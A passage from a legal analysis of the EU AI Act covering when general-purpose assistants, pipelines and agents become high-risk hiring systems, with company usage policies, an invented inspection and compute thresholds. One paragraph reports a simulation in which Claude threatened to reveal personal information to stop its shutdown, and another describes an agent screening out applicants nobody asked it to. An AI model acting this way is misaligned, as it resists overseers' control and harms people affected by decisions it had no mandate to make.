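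The argument for a single provider is sound, and Article 25(2) largely reflects it. But "puts it to a high-risk use" is broader than "modify the intended purpose", and would make the manager with forty applications a provider the first time they tried it. BSA's position also depends on the supplier's product having been low-risk originally, which is disputed for an assistant sold for every task.

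The main objection to both views is that they place a provider's duties on the people least able to perform them. The owner of a small firm cannot inspect the model's training data, retrain it or find out why it ranks one applicant above another. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that model providers generally have more expertise and resources than the companies that use their models. It cites the American experience of software companies shifting risk management onto users, which works badly when users have little practical control.

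In July, the European Union eased the burden slightly by letting all small and medium-sized firms set up the required quality management system in a simplified way, which the Act had previously allowed only for microenterprises. But the simplified paperwork still requires information that the employer may not have.

There is also a case for giving users some responsibility. Gardhouse and colleagues note that companies that deploy a system understand its setting better, and that a model provider cannot foresee every risk that arises once others connect the model to their own tools. Only the employer knows what the job involves and how much weight managers give to the ranking. An employer can also buy a hiring tool whose maker has already done the assessment. Article 25(1)(c) will probably discourage most small firms from building their own hiring system more than it will lead them to carry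 out the duties it imposes. That is reasonable when a firm knowingly sets up such a system, but harsh when a manager tries an assistant once.

### Using a product and designing a use for others

The use-plan theory helps to separate these two situations. On Houkes's account, someone who uses an object in a new way is still a user, but someone who devises a new plan for using it and passes that plan on is a designer. For example, a person who opens a paint tin with a screwdriver is still a user, but a company that sells screwdrivers with instructions for opening tins has designed a tin opener.

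A manager who asks an AI system once for the best five applicants is choosing a use for their own task. A personnel department that writes a shortlisting procedure for thirty recruiters is designing a use for others, and so is a consultant who sells a prompt for ranking applicants. The recruiters rely on the department's or the consultant's judgement that the procedure works, much as customers rely on a provider's, so it makes sense to ask whoever vouches for the procedure to test it.

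The distinction between designing for others and improvising cannot be the whole legal test, because the Act also covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use. A sole trader who builds an automatic system to screen applicants designs it for nobody else, but it still screens every applicant. Because the sole trader has settled on a plan to use repeatedly, this is closer to designing for others than to improvising. Whether there is a lasting plan is therefore a better test than how many people follow it.

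Someone who uses AI for personal purposes is not a deployer. But Article 25(1), which appears alongside the Act's definitions in SpringLex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*, also covers any "other third-party". Read literally, that could include a parent who asks an assistant to choose between six babysitters. It would be odd to exempt the parent from a deployer's light duties but impose a provider's heavy ones. The parent has also only used the assistant, which does not count as modifying it on the reading above.

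An individual who designs a use for others is in a different position. Suppose a hobbyist configures an assistant to score job applicants and publishes it for free, and employers start using it. The hobbyist cannot defend themselves by saying the assistant was free, and the employers are using it professionally even if the hobbyist is not.

### When a changed system is a different system

After a change of purpose, one might ask whether the employer is still using the same AI system. Ferrario answers this with the "function+" account of identity, which the philosophers Massimiliano Carrara and Pieter Vermaas developed for artifacts in general. Ferrario's version describes an AI system by three things:

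- its techno-function, which is what its designers built it to do;
- its trustworthiness profile, which is the set of standards for working properly in its context, such as accuracy, fairness and explainability; and
- its trustworthiness level, which measures how well it meets those standards at a given time.

A system is still the same system at a later date if and only if all three are the same on both dates. Two systems are identical at a given time if they share all three, even if they are made of different parts.

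Ferrario applies this criterion to a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains the system nightly for about a month. The provider also adds fairness constraints for older patients and a feature that explains what would have changed a patient's priority. Accuracy holds steady, and the provider insists that it is still the same system. Because the new constraints and explanations changed the standards for working properly, the criterion implies that it is a different system, unless the provider had planned for the changes.

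The same reasoning applies to an employer who sets up an office assistant to rank applicants. A good office assistant has to write clearly and summarise accurately, but a good hiring system also has to treat men and women fairly and give reasons a recruiter can check. Because both the function and the standards have changed, it is a different system and can require a new assessment, even though the employer has not changed the model.

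The account has limits as a legal test. A small improvement in accuracy changes a system's level, so on a strict reading a routine update produces a new system. The Act is less strict, since a provider can plan changes in advance and include them in its first assessment. Ferrario also treats the techno-function as equivalent to the intended purpose, but warns that this needs care with generative systems. If an assistant's function is producing text on request, that function does not change when an employer starts using it to rank applicants. Only the standards change, so an employer who adopts no standards for fair hiring could claim that nothing has changed.

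A system can get a new provider while remaining the same system. An agency that sells a CV-ranking tool under its own name is selling the same system, because the function, standards and performance are unchanged. The agency still becomes the new provider under Article 25(1)(a), because buyers now rely on the agency's name.

Ferrario's account helps more with interpreting the words "that specific AI system" in Article 25(2). Thousands of customers may use one assistant on the same servers, and only one, an employer, may have turned it into a hiring system. Ferrario observes that the Act has no test of its own for when two stand-alone high-risk systems count as the same. Comparing the systems' functions and standards would let an authority treat the employer's hiring system as separate from the other customers' assistant, although both run on the same model.

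### A hiring pipeline made of three modest tools

An employer can also create a new purpose by combining products. For example, a firm might rank people by combining tools from three suppliers, even though none of the tools is sold for that purpose.

| Tool | What it does | Why it may be exempt on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor | Copies qualifications and experience from each CV into a table | It performs a narrow procedural task |
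| Linker | Connects each requirement in a vacancy to the relevant entries in the table | It prepares material for a person to assess |
| Scheduler | Sends invitations and books interview times | It handles administration after someone has chosen the interviewees |

The firm then connects the linker to the scheduler. It counts how many requirements the linker has matched for each of the forty applications, and the scheduler automatically invites the five applicants with the most matches. The firm is now screening applicants with these tools, although nobody has sold it a hiring tool.

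Testing each tool separately would miss much of the risk. Suppose an applicant meets all eight of a vacancy's requirements. If the extractor and the linker each handle a requirement correctly 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that the applicant gets full credit is (0.95 × 0.95)^8, or about 44%. If the extractor is only 85% accurate on CVs from people who trained abroad, the chance for those applicants falls to (0.85 × 0.95)^8, or about 18%. The extractor's supplier might notice the gap of ten percentage points in its own tests, but only someone who tests the whole pipeline would see how much it affects who gets an interview.

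Under paragraph 75 of the European Commission's draft, several AI systems count as one for classification if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The exemptions for the individual tools then no longer apply, so companies cannot avoid the high-risk tier by dividing a product into harmless-looking parts. The firm's pipeline is high-risk on this test because it decides who gets an interview. It would probably also count as profiling, and so lose the exemptions anyway, because it automatically evaluates how well people are suited to a job.

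Paragraph 76 limits the rule by allowing a procedural or preparatory tool to remain exempt if it is separable and does not feed material into the decision. If a manager read all forty applications and chose five people without the tools, and the scheduler only booked their interviews, the scheduler would stay outside the high-risk system. The extractor and linker are harder to separate, because their output determines the number of matches.

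BSA objects that paragraphs 75 and 90 could turn the developer of a low-risk tool into a high-risk developer because of what a customer does later. This concern has some basis in paragraph 90, which says that a tool that performs a narrow procedural task "will still be classified as high-risk" if it forms part of such a combination, without making clear that this applies only within the combination. Yet paragraphs 77 and 78 make classification depend on the purpose that the provider defines and assesses before sale, and the extractor's supplier cannot assess a pipeline it doesn't know about.

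The better reading is that the pipeline is high-risk and the firm that assembled it is its provider, while the extractor remains exempt for a customer who only wants a table. The firm has changed the tools' purposes under Article 25(1)(c), and its suppliers must give it whatever cooperation the rest of Article 25 requires. If one company sold all three tools as a package and showed customers how to connect them, that company would be the provider instead. The Commission could answer most of BSA's objection by stating these rules in the final text.

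Horion, a lawyer quoted by the legal news service Out-Law, warns that self-assessment "significantly raises the stakes for providers" because one company's classification can affect others along the supply chain. For example, if the extractor's supplier offers a tool that scores applicants but wrongly classifies it as a simple extractor, customers may build on it without realising that they are already using a high-risk system.

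### Agents that choose their own steps

With the pipeline, an authority can at least see that someone connected the tools, but an AI agent can make the connections itself. An agent is a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, using tools such as email and a browser, with limited human supervision. The user normally sets the agent's task at run time, long after the provider has had to classify the agent. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes systems have reasonably clear boundaries when they go on the market, and that this assumption fits agents poorly.

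A user may choose an agent's goal without choosing how the agent pursues it. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a simulation by Anthropic in which its model Claude had a broad goal, such as promoting American industry, and access to a company's emails. When Claude learned from the emails that managers planned to shut it down, it threatened to reveal personal information unless they relented, which no reasonable user would have intended.

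An agent can also enter a high-risk area while doing an ordinary task. Suppose a manager tells an agent to fill a warehouse vacancy, and it collects the applications, ranks them and invites five people to interview. The manager didn't ask for a ranking but did ask the agent to recruit someone, so hiring is clearly the purpose of the task. If the firm uses the agent for every vacancy, the firm has a settled practice and has arguably become the provider of a hiring system.

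The case is less clear if the manager only tells the agent to deal with an overflowing inbox, and the agent finds forty applications, rejects thirty-five and forwards the rest. Nobody specified a hiring use, so it is hard to argue that the manager modified the agent's purpose. The agent cannot take over the duties either, because Article 25 assigns them to people and organisations.

Paragraph 75 also covers agents, but only if their linked actions together serve an "intended high-risk purpose". Paragraph 90 is broader. It rules out the exemptions for any tool that is part of a complex interconnected system "such as agentic AI systems", apparently whether or not the tool influences a decision. But losing an exemption matters only if the purpose falls within Annex III. The inbox agent would therefore be high-risk only if its provider had already sold it without consistent limits.

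If the manager discovers what the agent did and still leaves it in charge of the inbox, knowing that it will screen the next batch of applicants, that starts to look like adopting the practice. For the first batch, the provider is better placed than the manager to prevent the problem. It could train the agent to recognise when it is about to select people for a job, and to stop and ask before continuing. The agent would sometimes miss such a task, but when it did ask, the manager would have to make a deliberate choice, and the logs would record who made it.

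## Classifying the five cases

The theories of function and the Commission's draft guidelines can lead to different conclusions about the same assistant. The table shows whether ranking job applicants is part of the product's purpose in each of Cases A to E. The test of the designer's intention requires the maker to have communicated a plan for using the product in hiring. The test of selected or typical use requires that hiring either help to explain why the product stays on the market or make up a substantial part of its use. The capability test requires only that the product can rank applicants. The last column applies paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines.

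| Case | Designer's intention | Selected or typical use | Capability | Draft guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sold for everything | Probably not | Depends on the provider's records | Yes | Yes, so high-risk |
| B: terms exclude hiring, adverts show it | Yes | Probably, if the adverts attract recruiters | Yes | Yes, so high-risk |
| C: excludes hiring and refuses it | No | No | The model can, but the product usually refuses | No |
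| D: an employer gets C to rank applicants | Not the maker's, but perhaps the employer's | Not for the product, but perhaps for the employer's own set-up | Yes | Not for the maker, but the employer may become a provider |
| E: open-weight model with no stated use | No | Nobody can tell | Yes | Not yet a system |

### Where the tests disagree

In Case A, the provider's open invitation is too vague to be a use plan for hiring, but the draft treats it as covering hiring because nothing limits it. The draft's classification is better for allocating duties, because providers can't avoid them by being vague, but it is also the least secure in the table. If the Commission accepted BSA's proposal to exempt general-purpose systems that are not specifically designed for high-risk uses, Case A would probably no longer be high-risk. Case B probably still would be, because its adverts show the high-risk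 use.

The test of use could give either answer in Case A, since hiring might be a tiny share of the messages but an important source of income. The same test would give an odd result in Case B if the adverts failed and no recruiter subscribed, because hiring would then explain nothing about the product's survival, even though the provider had openly offered the assistant for hiring.

The capability test is hard to apply in Case C because the result depends on what counts as the product. The underlying model can rank applicants, but the assistant that customers buy usually refuses to. The Act classifies systems, so the refusals should count as part of the product. But then the result depends on how often people get around the refusals, as at least one employer did in Case D.

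The product is the same in Cases C and D, so the maker's position does not change. The employer's position depends on whether it has set up a lasting use of the product for hiring, which could make it a provider under Article 25. CEE Legal Matters describes a harder version, in which one employee uses an assistant to screen CVs, in breach of its usage policy and without management's knowledge. A single attempt would not amount to a lasting use, but screening for every vacancy would, even if management was unaware of it.

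Article 3(12) does not mention usage or capability, so in law they matter mainly as evidence. For example, heavy use by recruiters might prompt an authority to look for adverts promoting the system for hiring, but that use cannot replace the adverts.

### Why a bare model is not yet a system

The European Commission begins its draft by stating that only an AI system can be high-risk, so a product must meet that definition before its purpose matters. The Act defines an AI system as machine-based, designed to operate with some autonomy, and able to infer from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Under Recital 97, models are components of systems and need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems. This applies to language models even though they seem to do much of what the definition describes.

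The download in Case E is mainly a large file of numbers. To rank applicants, an employer needs to add software to run the model, a way to give it the applications, and somewhere to show the result. By adding these, the employer makes a system and puts it into service for its own use, which makes it the provider under the ordinary definition. It doesn't have to modify anybody's intended purpose to become the provider, because no earlier system existed.

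The classification changes if the publisher also offers a chat page where anyone can use the model. That page is a system, and the publisher is its provider. If the publisher describes it as an assistant for any task, it is in the same position as the provider in Case A. If the publisher says nothing about its purpose, the case is harder to classify, because paragraph 12 applies to materials that present a system as broadly applicable, and here there are none. The Act's exemption for open-source systems does not extend to high-risk ones, so an open-source licence would not help the publisher.

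### What makes an exclusion effective

The provider in Case C avoids the high-risk tier by excluding hiring, so the wording and placement of the exclusion matter. Under paragraph 12, limits must be clear, concrete and coherent across all the materials. The law firm Wilson Sonsini takes this to mean that broad disclaimers and generic contractual exclusions will not be enough. The Commission gives no sample wording, but its criteria suggest how an authority might treat some likely wordings.

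| What the provider writes | Likely effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Customers must obey all applicable laws" | None | It does not limit what the assistant is for |
| "Not for high-risk uses under the AI Act" | Weak | Customers have to know what Annex III contains |
| "No hiring decisions without human review" | None | It permits hiring |
| "Do not use this assistant to score, rank or shortlist job applicants", in every document | Strong | It names the tasks, and nothing contradicts it |
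| The same sentence, in the terms only, with adverts that show a shortlist | None | The adverts promote the excluded use |

The third row may surprise providers, but the European Commission says in the draft that human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system falls under Annex III, because it does not change the purpose or area of use. Human oversight is a duty that comes with high-risk status, so promising it cannot remove that status.

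Private exceptions also weaken an exclusion. CEE Legal Matters discusses a hypothetical in which OpenAI prohibits CV screening with ChatGPT except for a few valuable clients, which raises the question of whether all of ChatGPT would then be high-risk. If those clients get a separate version with its own instructions, one can convincingly argue that they have a different system with a different purpose. If they use the same product with only a letter of permission, the provider has shown that it considers the ordinary product suitable for hiring.

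Paragraph 12 does not require refusals, but an authority may still want to know whether the product's behaviour supports the exclusion. The recital on the European Union's new ban on AI-generated intimate images contains a possible standard for judging this. Safeguards are adequate under that standard if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, allowing for foreseeable attempts to get around them. Possible measures include refusal training, filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection. The provider must also respond when people report getting past the safeguards. This standard does not legally apply to hiring, but it is more realistic than requiring perfect prevention.

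### What four companies' policies allow

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November, prohibit customers from automating high-stakes actions "without human review" in sensitive areas, including employment, education, credit and law enforcement. A recruiter who checks a ranking before choosing whom to interview therefore seems to comply. But OpenAI also prohibits evaluating people by their personal traits, including by "profiling", and this prohibition could cover ranking applicants by suitability. A customer could read the policy as allowing or prohibiting this use, which makes it a poor exclusion. Police forces need OpenAI's approval, which it may give to particular partners for particular uses.

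Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in effect since 12 November, has one set of prohibitions for everyone and a separate set of requirements for high-risk uses. The company says it does not categorically exclude any industry. In the September 2025 version, the high-risk uses included CV screening, decisions on creditworthiness, and school admissions. A qualified professional had to review the output, and the customer had to disclose that it used AI. Anthropic said at the time that these requirements covered consumer-facing uses rather than dealings between businesses, so it was unclear whether they protected an applicant whom an employer screened internally. The same version prohibited several police uses, including predictive policing.

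Google's December 2024 Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy banned automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights in high-risk domains unless a human supervises them. Its examples of such domains included employment and finance, but not education or policing. Microsoft's 2025 code of conduct for its enterprise AI services required appropriate human oversight of decisions that affect someone's finances, job prospects or life opportunities. Microsoft had also barred US police departments from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition. Both companies may have changed these rules since.

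| Company | Hiring | Credit | Education | Law enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2026) | Allowed with human review | Allowed with human review | Allowed with human review | Forbidden without OpenAI's approval |
| Anthropic (2025 list) | Allowed with professional review | Allowed with professional review | Admissions allowed with professional review | Some uses forbidden, including predictive policing |
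| Google (2024) | Allowed with human supervision | Allowed with human supervision | Not among the examples | Not among the examples |
| Microsoft (2025) | Allowed with human oversight | Allowed with human oversight | Allowed with human oversight if life opportunities are at stake | Facial recognition forbidden for US police |

In these texts, all four companies restrict how customers use the assistant in hiring, credit and education, but none prohibits these uses outright. CEE Legal Matters notes that regulators might treat a high-risk use as acknowledged by the provider if it appears in an acceptable-use policy. Under the draft, an assistant with such a policy therefore looks more like Case A than Case C, unless its other materials exclude the use.

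The companies' marketing tends to confirm this in education. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Edu in May 2024, it suggested that the product could help university staff with grading and feedback. Anthropic promoted Claude for Education in April 2025 partly as a way to give students individual feedback on essays. Google and Microsoft have advertised tools that help teachers write quizzes and marking criteria, which is further from assessing students. Classification also depends on the setting. Wilson Sonsini explains that a system that grades university students falls within Annex III, but a similar one in a language-learning app that leads to no qualification does not.

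In hiring, the clearest marketing has been for separate products. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, introduced an AI Hiring Assistant for recruiters in October 2024. OpenAI announced a jobs platform in September 2025 that would use AI to match workers with employers. A company that sells a dedicated hiring product can more plausibly claim that its general assistant is for other things, if it says so. Google's guide to prompts for Gemini in its office software has a chapter for human resources staff, which covers tasks such as writing interview questions. This markets Gemini to recruiters, but writing interview questions is a different task from ranking candidates. Anthropic's 2025 policy named CV screening more directly than much of this marketing did.

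Finance and policing show why an authority should compare the exact use, not just the industry. Anthropic launched Claude for Financial Services in July 2025 mainly for market research and investment analysis, and OpenAI has publicised how Morgan Stanley's advisers use its models to search the bank's research. Microsoft offered its finance Copilot for tasks such as reconciling accounts, while Google's Lending DocAI, which predates Gemini, read mortgage documents for lenders. None of these uses involves scoring an individual's credit. According to the European Commission, even a tool that assesses creditworthiness is outside Annex III if its provider intends it only for assessing companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all launched government offerings in 2025, and Microsoft has long sold technology to public safety agencies. But government customers are not necessarily police forces, and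 the AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for national security.

### Inspecting the assistant in Case B

An authority cannot learn what a provider tells its customers from a few launch announcements, so it has to collect a larger sample. Suppose the provider in Case B launches its assistant in January 2028, when the high-risk rules apply, and a rejected applicant complains. The AI Office normally carries out the inspection if the provider also built the underlying model, and a national authority does so otherwise. The numbers in this inspection are invented.

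The inspector first asks for the instructions, technical documentation, terms of service, usage policy and standard contracts. The inspector also needs every advert the provider has run in the EU and the audience for each, as well as customer stories, sales presentations, prompt templates and emails to recruitment firms. Internal test results and the reasons for product changes can help explain ambiguous material. Under the July amendments, the AI Office can order access to the system, make the provider keep relevant data, and inspect its premises. If the provider defies a binding request, the EU allows periodic penalties of up to 5% of the provider's average daily turnover.

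The provider has run 600 adverts, 60 of them aimed at human resources staff. The inspector reads all 60, because they are the most likely to mention hiring, and finds that 24 show the assistant ranking applicants. The inspector then reads a random 90 of the other 540 and finds three more. Since 90 is a sixth of 540, this suggests about 18 such adverts in that group and about 42 in total, or 7% of the campaign.

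A random sample alone would be risky if the inspector wanted to clear the provider. If 16 of the 540 adverts showed a ranking, a sample of 90 would miss all of them about one time in twenty. A safer method would be to search the text of every advert, in each language, for words such as "candidate", "CV" and "shortlist", and use the sample to check what the search had missed.

The inspector reads all 40 customer stories. Five are about recruitment. Two of these describe only how a firm writes its job adverts, and the other three describe how the assistant picks the best applicants. A story that only gave the hours a recruiter had saved would probably be weak evidence, like the error statistics in the wristband case.

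To test refusals, the inspector buys ordinary subscriptions without identifying itself, which EU market surveillance law permits. It writes fictional applications and sends 300 requests in several languages. In 100 of them it asks directly for a ranking, and in another 100 it asks for the same thing in different words, such as "which five people best fit this description?" The last 100 are harmless, such as a jobseeker's question about their own CV, and are used to check whether the assistant refuses everything that resembles recruitment.

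| Evidence (invented) | What the inspector finds | Result in a credible Case C |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | Exclude hiring | Exclude hiring |
| Adverts aimed at human resources | 24 of 60 show a ranking | 0 of 60 |
| Sample of other adverts | 3 of 90 show a ranking | 0 of 90 |
| Customer stories | 3 of 40 describe a ranking | 0 of 40 |
| Direct requests refused | 15 of 100 | 96 of 100 |
| Reworded requests refused | 4 of 100 | 83 of 100 |
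| Harmless requests refused | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 |

The 123 adverts that the inspector read and found harmless do not outweigh the 27 that show a ranking. A company that advertises a van for deliveries and, in a few adverts, for school transport has offered it for both. The assistant is high-risk because the adverts and customer stories specify hiring as a use, and under paragraph 12 the terms cannot cancel what the provider promotes elsewhere.

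Refusing more requests would not by itself change this verdict. If the assistant refused 96 of the 100 direct requests, the provider would still have told recruiters that the assistant ranks applicants, and would also have misled them. If the materials consistently excluded hiring but the assistant refused only 15 requests, paragraph 12 would still favour the provider, but the inspector would have reason to look harder for hidden promotion, such as sales staff who explain how to word a request.

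The verdict would change if a reseller, acting without the provider's permission, had made the three customer stories and every advert with a ranking, including any the inspector had not read. The provider would also need to have had them removed within a week of finding out. The adverts and stories would then not be information supplied by the provider, and the provider's own materials would consistently exclude hiring. The inspector should in that case clear the provider and investigate the reseller. If emails showed that the provider had paid for the adverts or approved them, the original verdict would stand.

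The provider could also try to settle the case by offering commitments, such as withdrawing the adverts and strengthening the refusals. Under the July amendments, the AI Office may accept these commitments and make them binding. These changes would bring the product closer to Case C from then on. The AI Office can reopen the case if the provider breaks its commitments or supplied misleading information.

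### The exemption for minor tasks

The provider might argue instead that its adverts show only preparatory work, which Article 6(3) can exempt. The text Osborne Clarke reproduces lists four conditions, and meeting any one is enough. The examples here adapt the Commission's explanations to hiring.

| Condition in Article 6(3) | Might qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Copying each CV into a standard table | Marking CVs as "useful" or "less useful" |
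| Improving a completed human activity | Correcting the wording of a finished interview report | Proposing a different candidate |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Flagging an unusual decision for a person to review | Evaluating the recruiters who made the decisions |
| A preparatory task | Finding the employment rules that apply to a vacancy | Recommending whom to interview |

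The adverts in Case B do not qualify for the exemption because a ranked list evaluates particular applicants. It also profiles them, and profiling rules out the exemption whichever condition the provider relies on. The provider in Case A has a more basic problem, because each condition concerns what a system is *intended* to do, and a provider that offers an assistant for every task cannot also say that it intends the assistant only for minor ones. It could create a separate version that only puts CVs into tables and claim the exemption for that version.

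Article 6(4) requires a provider that claims the exemption to document its assessment before the product goes on sale. According to the European Commission, the document should describe the intended purpose, identify the condition that applies, and explain why the system falls within Annex III and why it does not profile anyone. In July 2026, legislators kept this duty and the duty to register the system in an EU database, but they no longer require the database entry to include a summary of the provider's reasons or a list of the countries where the system is on sale. Authorities can still request the full assessment, but a journalist or a rejected applicant who consults the database will learn less.

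An authority that doubts the claim can use Article 80, which the July amendments left unchanged. If it has sufficient reason to consider the system high-risk, it must evaluate the system against the conditions in Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines (European Commission, *Article 80*). This gives the guidelines practical force even though they are not binding. If the system proves to be high-risk, the authority must require the provider to bring it into compliance, and may set a deadline. A provider that misses the deadline faces a fine. A provider can also be fined for misclassifying its system to avoid the requirements, so its internal emails may matter again.

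These provisions leave a gap for assistants. Articles 6(4) and 80 concern systems that fall within Annex III but that the provider considers exempt. The provider in Case C instead claims that hiring is not part of its assistant's purpose at all, and the provider in Case B would say the same about its own assistant. On the wording of Article 6(4), neither has to document that claim or register its product. An authority can still investigate either provider under its general powers, as in the invented inspection, but no database entry will alert it. The Commission could ask providers of general-purpose systems to keep a short record of why they think each area of Annex III is outside the purpose, although only legislation could make this compulsory.

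### The costs of a wrong classification

If an authority wrongly treats a harmless product as high-risk, its provider pays for tests and paperwork that protect nobody. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a Commission estimate of EUR 23,850 to EUR 40,400 in extra compliance costs per system for certain high-risk systems. This sum would hardly matter to a large AI company but could stop a three-person firm from launching a product. The cost would probably be higher for a general assistant, since its provider might have to test it for many uses. Customers can also lose out if a provider avoids the high-risk duties by blocking everything that resembles recruitment, including a jobseeker's request for help with a CV.

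The opposite error lets an untested system make or influence decisions about people. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a product ranks 20,000 applicants a year and that the required testing would have prevented it from wrongly rejecting 2% of them, or 400 people. At the top of the range Mills reports, preventing each wrongful rejection in the first year would cost EUR 101.

An authority is often unsure whether a provider offers its product for hiring. If avoiding a wrongful rejection is worth EUR 500, the testing is worth 400 × 500 = EUR 200,000 when the product is used for hiring and nothing otherwise. Imposing the duties is then worthwhile if the probability of hiring use is above 40,400 ÷ 200,000, or about 20%. For a product that ranks only 1,000 applicants a year, the benefit would be at most EUR 10,000, so the duties would cost more than they are worth even if the authority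 were certain that the product was used for hiring.

The Act does not require authorities to make this calculation. A system intended for ranking applicants is high-risk even if few people use it, and the European Commission says that Article 6(3) involves no assessment of risk beyond its four conditions. This is partly because the value of a fair chance at a job is hard to express in euros, and partly because nobody knows how many users a product will have before it goes on sale. As a result, the high-risk tier will include some products whose compliance costs exceed any plausible benefit.

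The two errors also differ in how easy they are to discover. A provider with needless duties knows what they cost and can challenge the classification in court. Applicants usually do not know an assistant ranked them, and an employer that relies on a wrong classification will not think it has to tell them. CEE Legal Matters suggests that a rejected applicant might find out by requesting their personal data from the employer, which they would do only if they already suspected something.

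## Other grounds for assigning risk

A provider writes the materials that determine its product's intended purpose, so it has considerable control over the product's risk tier. It has less control over how capable the underlying model is or how many people use the service, and EU law already attaches duties to both. Scholars have also proposed assigning risk based on the purpose for which the training data was collected, or on the details of a particular situation in which AI could harm people.

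### Capability and the compute threshold

The AI Act has a separate tier for the most capable general-purpose models, which it describes as posing systemic risk. This risk comes from "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because it could harm health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Article 55 requires providers to test these models (including by trying to make them misbehave), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against attack. The Act's rules on models became enforceable on 2 August, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

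Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the figure that the Commission uses to identify general-purpose models. A common estimate for training a language model is six operations per parameter per token. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. Its provider would have to notify the Commission within two weeks but could argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as test results and number of users, and it can change the threshold.

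A fixed threshold becomes a worse guide to capability as developers learn to get more from the same computation. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, argues that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, although computation remains very important for research. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released this year, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. In a forum post in *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) says that this total includes reinforcement learning.

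Despite these figures, leading models could still fall within the EU's tier. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fit Anthropic's description and be at five times the threshold. Comparisons between individual models are more informative. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly the same pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. The Act also counts the operations used in later training, but that count does not measure how much ability they added.

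Anthropic chose which data to publish and designed the index, so outside evidence is useful. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, a model that needed 10^25 operations, the EU threshold, with 2019 methods and data would need about 2.3 × 10^23 with those of 2025. That is a large extrapolation, because the experiments used at most 10^19 operations, a millionth of the threshold.

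If efficiency gains on anything like this scale continue, some new models will have dangerous abilities while remaining below the threshold. Some older models above it will also stop meeting the definition of high-impact capabilities, which requires them to match the most advanced models.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier raised a more basic objection in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* while legislators were finishing the Act. They argued that assessing systemic risk means weighing social and ethical effects, which a count of operations cannot capture. The objection is not decisive, because the threshold only creates a presumption. A provider can also estimate the computation before training starts, when there is no model to test. Computation is therefore a reasonable way to decide which models to examine first, though a poor measure of how dangerous they are.

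Anthropic would rather judge finished models by their abilities, including how well they evade monitoring, and by how much AI contributes to developing new systems. Independent evaluators would have access to the companies' internal processes. Anthropic proposed this in a debate about slowing the development of the most advanced AI, not about classifying products. An authority using this approach would need far more expertise and access than it needs to check a number.

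Capability is the wrong measure of risk to the firm owner's forty job applicants. Tiers based on capability would group an assistant whose provider excludes use in hiring with one advertised for hiring if both used the same model. They would also leave out a crude program that rejects good applicants.

### Reach, and ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) notes that no chatbot had been given such a designation before. The Commission had to establish that ChatGPT was a type of service the DSA covers and that it had at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU.

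A search engine under the DSA must in principle let people search the whole web. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can search the web when answering users. This reasoning depends on what the service does, not on whether OpenAI mainly intends it for searching. A chatbot with the same audience but no web search would presumably not qualify. In Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, a Commission source says the conclusion would also have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, such as Grok.

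OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold for designation. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* now gives an average of 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that not all ChatGPT users use search and that chat does not necessarily search the web. OpenAI must assess risks from the designated service and its "related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for counting chat as a related system, but the Commission has not settled the question.

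By January 2027, OpenAI must start assessing and reducing ChatGPT's systemic risks, including risks to minors, mental well-being, fundamental rights and elections, and must submit to independent audits. These duties suit unintended harms that grow with the number of users. A slight slant in a chatbot's answers about a political party would hardly matter with a thousand users, but it might with 185 million. A test based on intended purpose would not cover this risk, because OpenAI does not sell ChatGPT for influencing elections.

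Designation could also give regulators better evidence about how people use assistants, which they now get mostly from the companies. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that approved researchers can request data to study systemic risks. Researchers might ask how often people in the EU use ChatGPT to rank job applicants, but they would have to connect the question to a systemic risk, and OpenAI might reply that the designation doesn't cover chat.

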